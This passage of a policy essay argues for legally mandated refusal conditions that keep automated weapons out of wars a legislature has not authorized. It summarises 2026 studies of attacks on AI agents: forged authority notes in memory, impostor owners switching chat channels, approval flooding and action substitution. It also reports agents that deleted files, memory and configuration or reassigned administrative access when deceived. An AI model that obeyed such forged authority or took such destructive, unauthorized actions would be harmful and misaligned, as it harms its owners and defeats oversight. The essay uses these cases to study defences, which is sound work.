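A real, current approval may also have been given for a different order. For example, an official approves a strike on a patrol boat, and someone attaches that approval to an order to strike a depot. European payment rules address this problem by tying the code a customer enters to one amount and one payee, so that changing either invalidates the code. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) presents a comparable system for AI agents. A gateway that the agent cannot reach stores the exact action and displays it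 to the user, whose phone signs a digest of it. Each approval expires and works only once, and the gateway carries out only the stored action. In more than 27,000 scripted trials, the system stopped every attempt to substitute another action or reuse an approval, while approvals not tied to an action let such attempts through every time.

The same method would work for the officials who approve the depot strike, since they can sign the target, the weapon and the time, but not for the legislature, which approves a war in general terms and cannot sign each strike. Step 5 therefore still has to connect a broad text to a particular target. Tying an approval to one action also doesn't help if the person approving has stopped paying attention. Kodathala and colleagues also simulated an agent that floods a human approver with requests, and it still succeeded 45 to 60% of the time.

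A signature does not protect against false statements or corruption by the person entitled to sign. President Trump's letter declaring that hostilities with Iran had "terminated" was genuine, but a machine that treated it as proof would have accepted his side of a legal dispute. Leong's outside program had the same weakness, because it could not tell whether a permit holder's request was legitimate. When a user with a valid permit asked for deletions within the permit's limits, the agent carried them out in 31 of 42 trials. A legislature can limit the damage by requiring the statement to come from someone who does not benefit from it, or by making a claim lapse unless the legislature confirms it within a few days.

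The last kind of spoofing withholds a true record from the machine instead of supplying a false one. If someone blocks the message that the legislature has ended the war, the machine goes on fighting under an authorization that was valid when it last checked. The remedy is to let authority lapse after a fixed period without contact. With a 24-hour limit, blocking a repeal could prolong the war by no more than a day, but an enemy could also stop the attack by jamming communications for more than a day. A longer limit would make the attack harder to stop by jamming, but would let the machine's own government prolong the war further by blocking a repeal. The exception for incoming missiles would at least let a jammed force defend itself against them.

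### A machine that sees only a fragment

Step 1 works only if the machine can detect that it is taking part in an attack. In a large operation, many systems could not. One might label buildings in satellite photographs, another plan a route around radar stations, and a third load coordinates into a missile, all of which are also routine tasks in peacetime exercises. These systems can miss the attack without being deceived, because each one's ordinary work covers only part of the operation. Someone who wanted to avoid the check could also divide an operation into pieces too small to need approval. Kodathala and colleagues include this kind of splitting among the twelve attacks they define.

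A designer could give every operation a signed number that leads back to its authorization, and have each system refuse work without one. This is better than having each system infer the larger operation from its own task, which would often require guessing. The system that plans routes, for example, would not need to know whether there was a war. But people could label a real operation as an exercise, so the strictest check should be at the weapon itself. A missile's control system can establish that it has a live warhead and a target abroad, regardless of the label.

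That would still miss operations that need consent even though the country's own forces never fire, such as the German radar flights over Turkey. A similar problem arises when a system passes target data to an ally. In these cases the operation number is the only protection, and it works only if whoever assigns it is honest.

### Fixed rules and weighted scores

Fixed rules in code always give the same answer from the same records, and an inspector can read them. Programmers have turned law into code since at least 1986, when researchers expressed the British Nationality Act as a logic program. More recently, the French finance administration has coded parts of its tax law in a language that places each line beside the statutory text it implements. Blycha and colleagues report that most such work is still at the pilot stage and concerns areas such as taxes and benefits, where the rules are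 precise. A ninety-day limit would be easy to code, but a phrase like "depots that supply the navy" would be hard to code unless someone first listed the depots.

A designer who finds yes-or-no rules too rigid might give each piece of evidence a weight and act if the total is high enough. Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, argues against this in a paper from April 2026. It proposes a "Right-to-Act" rule, under which an action goes ahead only if every required condition holds. A weighted system instead calculates

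S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ

where each x is a signal between 0 and 1 and each w is its weight, and it acts if S reaches a threshold θ. To prove that the two systems differ, Lavi constructs a case in which a required condition fails but the other signals reach θ without it. The weighted system then acts, and the Right-to-Act rule does not.

The depot order shows how this could happen. Suppose the machine fires when an order scores at least 0.7, and four signals add 0.25 each: the order comes from a genuine commander, the target is on the approved list, the strike follows the rules of engagement, and the legislature has voted. An order that meets only the first three scores 0.75, so the machine fires even though the legislature hasn't voted.

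Raising the threshold to 0.8 would block that order, but the machine would still fire if it were only 20% confident that there had been a vote and entered that as 0.2, because the total would be exactly 0.8. Only a threshold of 1 makes all four conditions strictly necessary, and the score is then a list of requirements. Lavi also concludes that a score can guarantee a required condition only by becoming a hard rule.

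The proof is simple and correct, but Lavi leaves the designer with the difficult choice of which conditions to require. The paper's possible examples include proportionality and justification. A military designer who adopted those would bring back the judgement of a war's merits that a process check is supposed to avoid. The paper reports no implementation or test, and its only case is a hypothetical website that suspends a user's account on strong but unverified suspicion.

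Requiring an order to pass every test also blocks more valid orders as tests are added. If each of six required tests wrongly rejects a valid order 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9%. Letting the system answer "cannot tell" and refer the order to a named human body reduces the harm, provided that body can answer in time.

### Language models as readers

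A language model could read a resolution as the legislature wrote it and assess whether the depot supplies the navy, but it could also accept claims it should not. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether models accept false claims of authority, and the results depended heavily on how the claim reached the model.

In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026), a user told each of five assistants, without offering proof, that they had helped develop it. All five said they could not verify this. The researchers then asked each assistant to write its own test of the claim. Claude refused, and ChatGPT asked questions but maintained that the answers could show only knowledge, not identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama each wrote a test, marked the answers and declared the user verified, although the answers came from public information and general engineering knowledge. Qwen and Mistral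 said that verification gave the user no extra access, and Llama still refused to give out secrets. Abbas and Xu report one outcome per model, so the experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often.

An impostor may also succeed by changing channels. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a two-week exercise in attacking AI agents, in which a researcher took the display name of an agent's owner on the chat service Discord. In the existing channel, the agent checked the account's permanent ID and refused to obey. When the researcher opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the refusal, it accepted him as the owner. According to Kodathala and colleagues, it then deleted its own memory and configuration files and reassigned administrative access. A military system that checked identity on one network but relied on a name on another would be vulnerable to the same attack.

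Leong ran the largest of these tests. An agent managing files found a forged notice in its memory, claiming special authority, with an order to delete a folder. Next to it was another record with an instruction to keep the files. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all models from 2025, each called the delete function in all 150 trials. Without the forged authority, they did so in 0%, 36% and 62% of trials, respectively. Authority was only part of the explanation, because in a separate control all ten model services tested also obeyed a casual request that gave a reason and claimed no authority.

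The rates fell sharply when Leong varied the wording. With fifty different prompts on 29 model services, the average was 1.2%, 12.9% or 20.2%, depending on which delete calls counted. In another test, with new prompts and instructions that explicitly prohibited deletion, it was 1.8%. Leong has withdrawn several claims from an earlier version of the paper and has released no data or code, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Even so, the range shows that a designer who had tried only one wording could have concluded either that the models were almost safe or that they always failed.

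In a related experiment, *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026), a claim of authority had no measurable effect, but in every control case where the user had not given permission, the agent asked to do the unauthorized thing anyway, with or without the claim. In another, *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had AI reviewers check requests against a policy document. Each request contained a reason to reject it, and the reviewers approved more often when another AI lied to them. Part of the increase may be because the lying AI could keep trying after a rejection and the honest one could not.

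How well a model catches attacks can depend more on the information it is given than on which model is used. Kodathala and colleagues had 15 language models decide whether to approve an agent's actions. When the models saw the agent's own description, they caught 30% of the attacks. When they saw a record that trusted software had produced from the action itself, they caught 98%, though they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. In one case, the agent had added a secret recipient to an email and left this out of its description. All 15 models approved the email when shown the description but refused it when shown the record.

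These experiments involved emails, files and chat accounts rather than orders to fight, but they suggest a way to divide the work between fixed code and a language model. The code should check signatures, dates and the number of approvals. If a language model helps check whether an order is within the scope of the authorization, it should read the signed resolution and the order itself, not a staff officer's summary, and it should never be able to approve an order that the code has rejected.

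### The AULA design

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), published by Blycha and colleagues in November 2026, divides the work in much this way. Each AI system has an entry in an independent register that links it to a legally responsible person or organisation. Legal documents that pair ordinary text with code set out the system's powers and limits. A separate component, the "legal interlock", checks each significant act against those documents before the system carries it out.

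The interlock gives one of four verdicts. "Allow" and "deny" follow from the documents and the recorded inputs. "Escalate" sends the question to a responsible person, and "forward" passes it to the server that holds the system's current legal status. A machine-learning component can deny an act, escalate it or require another approval, but it cannot turn a "deny" into an "allow". A fooled language model could therefore miss an objection, but it could not cancel one raised by the code. For each act, the interlock records the system's identity, the version of the document, the verdict, the time and a digest of what the system sent or received.

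Under the section on defence, rules of engagement and mission plans would become documents of this kind. Chosen types of attack would require "allow" verdicts from several designated officers, each through a separately run interlock. A drone out of contact would follow the limits it carried at launch, and its authority would end when it reached them. A system directed by another would receive only part of that system's authority. This arrangement resembles the signed operation number that a system with a narrow view would need.

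AULA starts from an officer's approved plan, however, and that plan could be formally valid even if the war was unauthorized. The documents can refer to legislation in force, so a designer could add a clause requiring the legislature's consent, but Blycha and colleagues do not work out such a clause. Their worked military example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone, and they leave lethal autonomous weapons to another paper.

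Some evidence supports the general approach of putting rules outside the model. Blycha and colleagues cite tests of a similar layer of fixed software for government advice services in two Australian states. Across about 12,600 scored answers, the layer improved all four models tested, but the tests covered single answers to questions, not actions. In an earlier study, one version presented every source in its register as authoritative. It was more vulnerable to instructions hidden in those sources than ordinary document retrieval, until the researchers added an integrity check. A military register of authorizations would be an obvious target for the same kind of attack.

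AULA has no published test results. Blycha and colleagues describe its main safety properties as design claims that still need a formal specification and a full account of possible attacks. They say this account must cover several threats, including an interlock that forges or suppresses its own records and a malicious operator of the central server. A simulation comparing AI agents with and without AULA is under way on a supercomputer, and they plan to report its results separately.

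## Refusal conditions written into law

An engineer who builds a refusal condition into a weapon can also remove it. If a legislature writes the condition into a statute, the armed forces cannot legally use the weapon without it, and a court can decide whether they have complied. No known statute sets such a condition for orders to start a war. American senators proposed several limits on military AI in 2026, but their bills would regulate how the Pentagon uses AI without specifying when the AI must refuse an order.

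### What the law has to specify

A refusal condition for war authorization has six parts:

- the orders it covers, such as any order to attack a target in another country
- the proof the machine needs before it obeys, such as a resolution in the legislature's register
- the default if the result is unclear
- the exceptions, such as shooting down an incoming missile
- who may waive the condition, and for how long
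- the remedy if the machine refuses a lawful order

A law that defines which orders it covers must also define which machines it covers. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points to the lack of an agreed definition of "autonomous weapons" as a gap in the Pentagon's plans for AI in weapons. If the law used that phrase, officials could avoid the law by calling a weapon semi-autonomous. It would be safer to cover any system whose software controls the release of a weapon, whatever the armed forces call it.

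An exception applies automatically when certain facts are present, while a waiver is a decision by someone with the power to set the condition aside. In early December 2026, Democrats in Congress were pressing to limit spending on offensive operations against Iran while still allowing self-defence, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). Self-defence would need no waiver under such a clause, but someone would have to decide which operations were defensive.

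Drafters of these laws can easily forget to provide a remedy for wrongful refusals. A commander whose machines wrongly refuse to fight needs a ruling within hours, whereas a court can compensate the victim of an ordinary legal mistake years later. After the ruling, the armed forces must correct the fault in every copy of the software.

### A draft law

The country in the depot example could pass a law like this one:

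1. A weapon system must not carry out an order to attack a target in another country unless it has confirmed, from the legislature's register, a resolution that is in force when the weapon fires and that covers the opponent, the place and the type of attack.
2. If the records do not settle the matter, the system must hold the order and send the question to a panel of three judges. If the panel has not ruled within six hours, the system must refuse.
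3. Section 1 does not apply to:
   - destroying an incoming missile or drone, or returning fire at an attacker who is still shooting
   - attacks on the forces of a state that has attacked the country, for 72 hours after its attack began, if three of five named officials, at least one of them from the opposition, have approved
   - attacks needed to protect forces that are withdrawing, for 30 days after a resolution expires
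4. Only the legislature may waive section 1, by a recorded vote and for no more than 30 days at a time.
5. A commander may appeal against any refusal to the panel, which must rule within six hours. If the refusal was wrong, the system must carry out the order when the commander repeats it. The armed forces must correct the fault in every copy and report it to the legislature within seven days.

Suppose the neighbour fires forty missiles at an air base at 3 a.m. The air-defence system shoots at them immediately, because section 3 exempts incoming missiles. At 3.20 the government orders a strike on the launchers. Three officials, one of them from the opposition, approve it by 3.45, and the strike goes ahead without a vote. The legislature then has until 3 a.m. on the fourth day to pass a resolution.

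The draft works less well if the attacker is hard to identify. Radar can trace a missile to its launch site, but drones released from an unmarked cargo ship could belong to several countries. The machine would have to refer the question to the judges, and a six-hour wait is long in such a war. The law could instead let the officials who approve the strike also certify who attacked. The machine would then check only their certificate, and they would be responsible if they named the wrong country.

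The draft also requires a resolution for any strike made before the country is attacked, even if the neighbour's missiles are on their launchers. The legislature could add the words "or is about to attack", but somebody would then have to judge the threat, and a government that wants a war can usually claim there is one. If officials make that judgement, the AI doesn't have to, but the government can then use the emergency exception to start a war without a vote.

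An attack might also prevent the legislature from meeting, in which case the machines would stop attacking on the fourth day, although they would still shoot down missiles. Germany's constitution addresses this problem by allowing a joint committee of members of the Bundestag and of the chamber that represents the states to take parliament's place in a state of defence. The draft would need a similar provision.

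An expired mandate seems simpler to handle. If the resolution allows 90 days of attacks, the machine refuses to strike the depot on day 91, even if the commander is sure that a majority supports renewal. The draft counts the moment of firing, so a missile fired two minutes before midnight on day 90 may land after midnight. A drone that takes off on day 90 but has not attacked by midnight must return.

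The most likely mistake is clerical. If the legislature renews the resolution at 11 p.m. on day 90, an hour before it expires, but the register's staff don't publish the renewal until 9 a.m., the machines will refuse authorized orders for nine hours. An appeal could shorten the gap, but requiring publication before the old mandate expires would be simpler.

A government could abuse the exception for withdrawing forces by describing a month of bombing as protection for a very slow withdrawal. A limit on distance would help, because the machine can measure whether a target is close enough to threaten the departing ships. It can also check whether the ships are moving away.

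### Law-following AI

The draft concerns one legal requirement, but *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes a much broader condition, under which AI agents in high-stakes government work would refuse any action that breaks a core set of laws, even when a superior orders it. O'Keefe directs research at the Institute for Law & AI, and Ramakrishnan teaches at Yale Law School.

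O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan begin their argument with "AI henchmen", agents trained to be loyal only to whoever directs them. A human official given an illegal order has reason to fear prison or disgrace. An AI agent cannot be punished in any way that matters to it, so a merely loyal one would break the law whenever that helped its superior, and might do it more competently than a person. They hope no human soldier would kill a president's rival, but imagine that a SEAL Team 6 made up of AI henchmen might. They also imagine tax agents that choose whom to audit by political loyalty and leave no record of it.

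They argue that punishing the people behind the agents would not be enough, because American law gives the government and its officials broad immunity from lawsuits. They also think it wrong for public servants to decide whether to obey a law by weighing the penalty for breaking it. An official should refuse an illegal order when given one, and so should a machine doing the official's job.

The comparison with human officials is weaker for war than for murder. American soldiers are not realistically going to be punished for fighting in a war that Congress never authorized, and military courts have refused to let them raise the question of authorization. When the order is to start a war, human soldiers are already fairly close to the henchmen that O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan fear. Checking for authorization would therefore add a restraint that hardly exists today, whereas law-following AI is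 mainly meant to preserve existing restraints.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want the agents to follow a core set of laws, because they consider it impracticable to make them follow every law that applies to people. The core would include constitutional and criminal law and would protect people's basic interests, their rights and political institutions. They leave the exact list of laws to later research. They are firmest about AI that exercises the government's most coercive powers at home. Among these powers they list surveillance, investigation, prosecution, policing and imprisonment, but not war abroad.

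The law imposes duties only on persons, so an AI agent cannot currently break it. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose making AI agents "legal actors", which would have duties but not necessarily rights. Congress could then fund government AI on the condition that the agency first prove, by a specified test, that the agents obey the law. A refusal condition for war does not need this change, because it can place the duty on the armed forces that buy and operate the weapon.

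A law-following agent and an agent that only checks process would often disagree. If ordered to shoot prisoners in a properly authorized war, the law-following agent would refuse because the act is a crime, while the process-checking agent would find nothing wrong. If ordered to bomb the depot when no vote had been held, an agent using a process check built on the draft law would refuse, but a law-following agent would first have to work out whether the constitution required a vote.

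That difference comes from how each system uses the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan point out that older scholarship expected programmers to translate law into code, whereas modern AI can read vague legal language directly. But reading the language well does not settle what it requires. An American agent bound by the Constitution would still face the question about presidential wars that Goldsmith called inscrutable. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that they have no standard yet for how an agent should act under legal uncertainty. The draft law avoids much of this uncertainty by requiring a particular document.

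O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan prefer law to a company's own ethical principles as the main limit on an agent's obedience, because a democratic process produced the law and anyone can read it. Much the same reasoning underlies the case against letting a machine judge whether a war is just.

### The American rules of 2026

None of the main American instruments of 2026 requires a machine to refuse an unauthorized war:

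| Instrument | Status in late 2026 | Whom it binds | Must the machine refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate military AI bills | Proposed in May and June; parts copied into the Senate's defence bill | The Pentagon | No; some uses are banned, but people must obey the ban |
| Annual defence bill | Passed by the House, stalled in the Senate | The Pentagon | No |
| Directive 3000.09 | In force; revision ordered | Pentagon staff and commanders | No |
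| "All lawful uses" contract term | Demanded by the Pentagon, refused by Anthropic | The company that signs | No; it removes the company's limits on lawful uses |

Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six Senate bills. The bills most often prohibit AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons, AI surveillance of people in the United States, and lethal force without meaningful human judgement. Senator Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act consists almost entirely of these bans. The other bills mostly cover testing, training, record-keeping and command.

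The bills contain several parts that a refusal condition would need. Senator Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for further review. Senator Kelly's would preserve records of targeting decisions, and Senator Schiff's would make a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements.

The bills' exceptions and waivers vary in strength. Slotkin's bill would let the defence secretary waive the ban on autonomous killing in "extraordinary circumstances" if the weapon makes no more errors than a trained person. A bill by Senators Coons and Reed would exempt weapons that the secretary considers safer and more reliable than the alternatives, as long as people supervise them continuously and Congress is notified and does not object. In both cases, the official who wants the weapon also decides whether the condition for using it is met. The Coons–Reed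 bill is the better model for a war-authorization rule because Congress could reject an exemption, although its silence would count as consent.

The Senate version of the annual defence bill includes many of these ideas but drops Slotkin's waiver. It would also require "ultimate human responsibility", which means, among other things, that a person can oversee the weapon during an attack, intervene and stop it. The abilities it names are mainly ways of stopping a weapon, so a person would still have them if the machine could also refuse orders to attack. The provision would not help against an unauthorized war, because the responsible human may be the commander who was ordered to start it.

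The House passed its version of the bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. An attempt to begin debate in the Senate had failed on 14 July by 50 to 46, and the Senate had not taken the bill up again by mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Staff of the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not finish it by 3 January 2027, the bills expire and the new Democratic majorities start again.

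Congress never authorized the war with Iran, and opposition to the war was a large part of what held up the bill containing Congress's most detailed rules for military AI. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that most Democrats voted against the House bill, and blocked the Senate's, because they opposed the war. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said that supporting any defence measure amounted to supporting the war.

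The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomous weapons, DoDD 3000.09, in 2012 and last revised it in 2023. After the presidential memorandum of 5 June, the deadline for a new version was early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published one since. An official told NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This does not rule out anything specific, but it is close to the opposite of a refusal condition, which would give the software a role in ensuring lawful use. The House defence bill would also require a revision, with rules on human responsibility, auditing and intervention. A directive is a weaker place for a refusal condition than a statute, because the department it restrains can rewrite it.

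### A refusal that a company chose

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows what can happen when a supplier sets the limits. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude for weapons development, foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Both limits concern what the system does, so they would apply whether or not a war was authorized.

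On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Amodei publicly refused. Hegseth then accused the company of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", according to the appeals court, as extracted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which let the Pentagon exclude its products. Just Security reports that the Pentagon signed a contract with OpenAI instead.

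Anthropic challenged two supply chain risk designations made under different statutes and won one of the cases. In August a federal court in California struck down the designation based on a law about risks from an "adversary". It also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation was based on a law covering the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, and the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain uses. The judges considered the company's "noble intentions" irrelevant, though they did not doubt them.

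The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority also cited evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and accepted as reasonable the Pentagon's fear that a refusal during an operation could cost lives. The dissenting judge read the law as requiring malicious intent.

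On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. If the ruling stands, a company that voluntarily built a process check into its model could lose its military contracts for the same reason. A check required by Congress should be safer, since the Pentagon could hardly call a supplier unreliable for complying with the law.

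### Whom the default favours

A machine's default, which is what it does when it can't tell whether a war was authorized, matters most where the law is vaguest. The default would seldom apply to the German frigate in the Red Sea, because records settle most questions about that mission's authorization. In the American war with Iran, lawyers disagreed about whether the president needed a vote in Congress and whether the fighting had legally stopped. A machine applying that law would have returned "unclear" for much of the war, so its default would have determined whether it fought.

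If the machine refuses in unclear cases, the president has to persuade Congress to pass a clear authorization, and inaction by Congress has the same effect as a no vote. If the machine acts in unclear cases, opponents of the war have to pass a clear prohibition, which the president can veto. Neither default is neutral, but refusing fits a constitution that gives the legislature the power to decide whether to go to war.

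Existing institutions often resolve legal doubt in the government's favour. Steptoe reports that the appeals court in the Anthropic case held that it should read ambiguities in the supply-chain law this way because national security was at stake. A weapon that followed the same approach would act, rather than refuse, when it was unsure whether a war was authorized.

Referring the question to a panel of judges doesn't settle what the machine should do if they don't answer. The draft law therefore has a second default: the machine refuses if the panel hasn't answered within six hours. If the machine obeyed instead, a government that expected to lose the ruling could keep the judges from meeting until the war was over.

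A single default for every order would be too crude. Refusing is reasonable before the first strike on a country at peace, when delay usually keeps more options open than it closes. But stopping in the middle of a landing could leave soldiers on a beach without air cover. While judges decide whether the war was authorized, the law could let machines keep protecting troops already in the field but require them to refuse attacks on new targets.

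### Who settles unclear words

Forethought describes three ways for an AI system to settle an unclear rule. It can go by what the rule's drafters intended, refer the question to a committee, or follow the text alone. Each method would let someone manipulate the result in a different way.

A resolution might allow attacks on "depots that supply the navy", and an order might name a depot that mainly serves the army but sent one truckload of shells to a naval base a year ago.

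The legislature probably wanted to stop the navy's attacks, so a machine that followed its intention would probably spare the depot. But several hundred members voted for the resolution, not all for the same reason, and the machine would have to choose among their speeches. If it treated the minister who drafted the text as its author, he could say after the vote that he had always meant the text to cover every depot in the country.

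A committee could hear both sides and explain its answer. But whoever appoints the committee could gain control of the war's scope, and a committee that meets in secret could gradually broaden its reading of the resolution, one depot at a time. It might also be too slow. Publishing its reasons would limit the risk of abuse and reduce delays over time, since the machine could apply an earlier ruling to the next similar depot.

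Following only the text leaves the least room for later opinions, but it rewards people who find loopholes. A machine that does this might count the single truckload as "supply". It might also refuse to hit a depot that arms the coastguard because the resolution mentions only the navy, even if coastguard boats were doing most of the shooting.

The best arrangement would probably rely on the text alone for dates, numbers and named places, and leave the rest to a committee. The committee could consider what the law's drafters said before the vote, but not afterwards. A machine that guessed at the drafters' intentions by itself would come closest to making the political judgments that a process check is meant to avoid.

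### How often a refusal would be wrong

Even an accurate check can produce many false refusals if almost all orders are authorized. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 orders are unauthorized, and that the check misses 5% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the 990 authorized ones. About half of its refusals would then be false. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for such a system.

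| | Authorized orders | Unauthorized orders |
|---|---|---|
| Machine obeys | 980.1 | 0.5 |
| Machine refuses | 9.9 | 9.5 |

The machine refuses 19.4 orders on average, and 9.9 of those refusals (51%) are wrong. A commander who assumed that a given refusal was a mistake would therefore be right slightly more often than not.

The fewer unauthorized orders a government gives, the larger the share of refusals that are mistaken. If 1 order in 1,000 is unauthorized, a check that refuses 95% of unauthorized orders and 1% of authorized ones will, on average, correctly refuse 0.95 orders per 1,000 and wrongly refuse 9.99, so 91% of its refusals are mistakes. After ten false alarms, officers would have good reason to expect the next refusal to be mistaken too, and might pressure the panel to overrule a correct one.

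Reducing the false-refusal rate helps more than catching the last few unauthorized orders. If 10 of every 1,000 orders are unauthorized, cutting the false-refusal rate from 1% to 0.1% leaves about 1 wrong refusal for every 9.5 correct ones. If the system caught every unauthorized order but the false-refusal rate stayed at 1%, about half of its refusals would still be wrong.

An appeal can also reverse wrong refusals, but it can release unauthorized orders that the check had caught. If the panel overturns 90% of the wrong refusals and 5% of the correct ones, wrong refusals fall from 9.9 to about 1, but the number of unauthorized orders that the machines carry out rises from 0.5 to almost 1.

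Without an appeal, the check blocks 9.9 lawful orders and 9.5 unlawful ones, so about half its refusals are wrong. It is still worth having if an unauthorized attack does, on average, slightly more harm than blocking an authorized one. That seems likely for the first strike of a war and much less likely for the four-hundredth strike of a campaign, which is a reason to apply the strictest test to new opponents and new areas.

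The averages also hide a risk, because a mistaken reading of one resolution would block every order that depends on it.

### The commander-in-chief

The American Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief of the armed forces. Opponents of a refusal condition could argue that programming weapons to disobey him would give Congress part of that command. This argument is persuasive against a law dictating which hill machines attack in an authorized war, but much weaker against a law requiring them to refuse to fight in a war Congress has not authorized, because the Constitution gives Congress the powers to declare war, raise armies and make rules for the armed forces.

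In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held that a navy captain's orders did not protect him from paying damages for a seizure that Congress had not authorized. During a naval conflict with France, Congress had allowed the navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports. The navy's orders under President Adams also covered ships coming from those ports. Captain George Little followed the orders and captured the *Flying Fish*, a Danish ship that had left a French port. Checking the ship's direction against the act would have shown that Congress had not authorized the seizure.

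The case concerned an act limiting a naval campaign, and it does not show that Congress may stop a president from defending the country. Lawyers widely accept that the president may repel a sudden attack without waiting for a vote, so an American refusal condition without that exception would probably be invalid. The draft's opposition signatory would also have to change, because members of Congress may not hold executive office.

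O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan raise the related worry that a law-following requirement might intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. They believe there are good answers but want the case to be "airtight", given the current Supreme Court's sympathy for presidential power. A narrow condition is easier to defend against this objection, because the president could keep his own opinion of what "hostilities" means and the machine would still look for a resolution in the register.

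Congress would have its strongest legal case if it used its control of funding, as O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest for government AI in general. Congress has no obligation to buy military robots, so it could fund only weapons that contain the check. A president who disliked the condition would still command every soldier and weapon he had before. The constitutional objection hardly arises in Germany, where constitutional law already makes most armed deployments depend on the Bundestag.

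### Whether armies would buy such machines

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that armies do not want machines that refuse orders. Commanders have good reasons for this, since they cannot reason with a missile as they could with a soldier, and a refusal at the wrong moment may get their own troops killed. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any policy must also account for what adversaries are doing. An enemy whose weapons do not check for authorization would have fewer delays.

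Militaries already accept weapons that will not work without permission. A Minuteman crew cannot launch its missile alone, and the Air Force treats this restriction as part of what makes the weapon safe to own. Commanders know in advance exactly what a launch requires and can practise it. A published refusal condition could be just as predictable, whereas a refusal that emerges from a company's training of a language model is harder to anticipate. The Pentagon's objection to Claude therefore only partly applies to refusal conditions written into law.

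The check would also put a military at less of a disadvantage against an enemy than it might seem, because it would have most of its effect before a war begins. If an enemy attacks first, the draft law lets machines defend themselves at once and strike back after three approvals. In a war that the legislature has authorized, the machine can load the resolution beforehand and compare each target with it in a fraction of a second. The serious delays would come in wars that the legislature had not approved, and the check is intended to cause those delays.

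Armies also do not decide alone what they buy. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, so the refusal made little difference to what the military could do. A statute would bind every supplier, so none could gain an advantage by accepting terms that others refused.

A legislature cannot make an army want machines that make this check. If the check causes too many false refusals, commanders may keep using remotely piloted drones and older missiles, which have no software that could perform it. A president could then use those weapons to start an unauthorized war. The law would still keep the most automated part of the force out of that war, and the president would need human crews for the rest.

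## Capture of the rules, the signatories and the software

A president who wants to use automated weapons in an unauthorized war could either spoof the process check with false evidence or capture it. Capture means changing the rules, people or software behind the check so that it works as designed but in the captor's favor. If the president forges three officials' signatures on the order to strike the depot, the check records approvals that nobody gave. Better cryptography would prevent that forgery. It would not help if he replaced the officials with friends who sign whatever he sends them, because the check would then correctly record three approvals.

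### Where someone could take control

A majority of the legislature can repeal the law behind the check or, under the draft law, waive it for 30 days at a time. Either step requires a public vote, so opponents can campaign against the change, challenge it in court and try to win the next election. Emergency powers are more dangerous because one person can often invoke them. A president who may suspend ordinary laws in an emergency could suspend the check and order a strike within an hour. The weapons could be designed to keep applying the check until the legislature confirmed the suspension, but the constitution would have to allow that, since a statute cannot remove a power that the constitution grants.

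Government lawyers can secretly change what a statute means without changing its text. In July 2010 the Office of Legal Counsel approved the killing of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen and al-Qaeda propagandist in Yemen, partly because it thought the 2001 authorization covered him. A drone strike killed him in September 2011. The public first read the opinion, partly redacted, in June 2014, after a court ordered its release. Under the draft law, government lawyers might similarly conclude that disabling a radar station is not an "attack". If engineers put that definition into the weapons, the check would allow such strikes and outsiders would not know why. The legislature could require the weapons to use only published definitions and send its own inspectors to read the code. It would need the same safeguards against a committee that interpreted the law in secret.

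Whoever appoints the signatories can choose people who will sign. Dismissing an official for refusing to sign causes a scandal, but filling vacancies with loyalists over several years may attract little attention, and blackmail may attract none. Requiring more signatures barely helps if one person might control all the signatories, as in the example where this possibility raised the risk of a bad order to 5.8%. Having different institutions appoint them for fixed terms works better. The machine could also ignore signatures from anyone who took office in the last 90 days, so that a president could not get approval by replacing signatories during a crisis.

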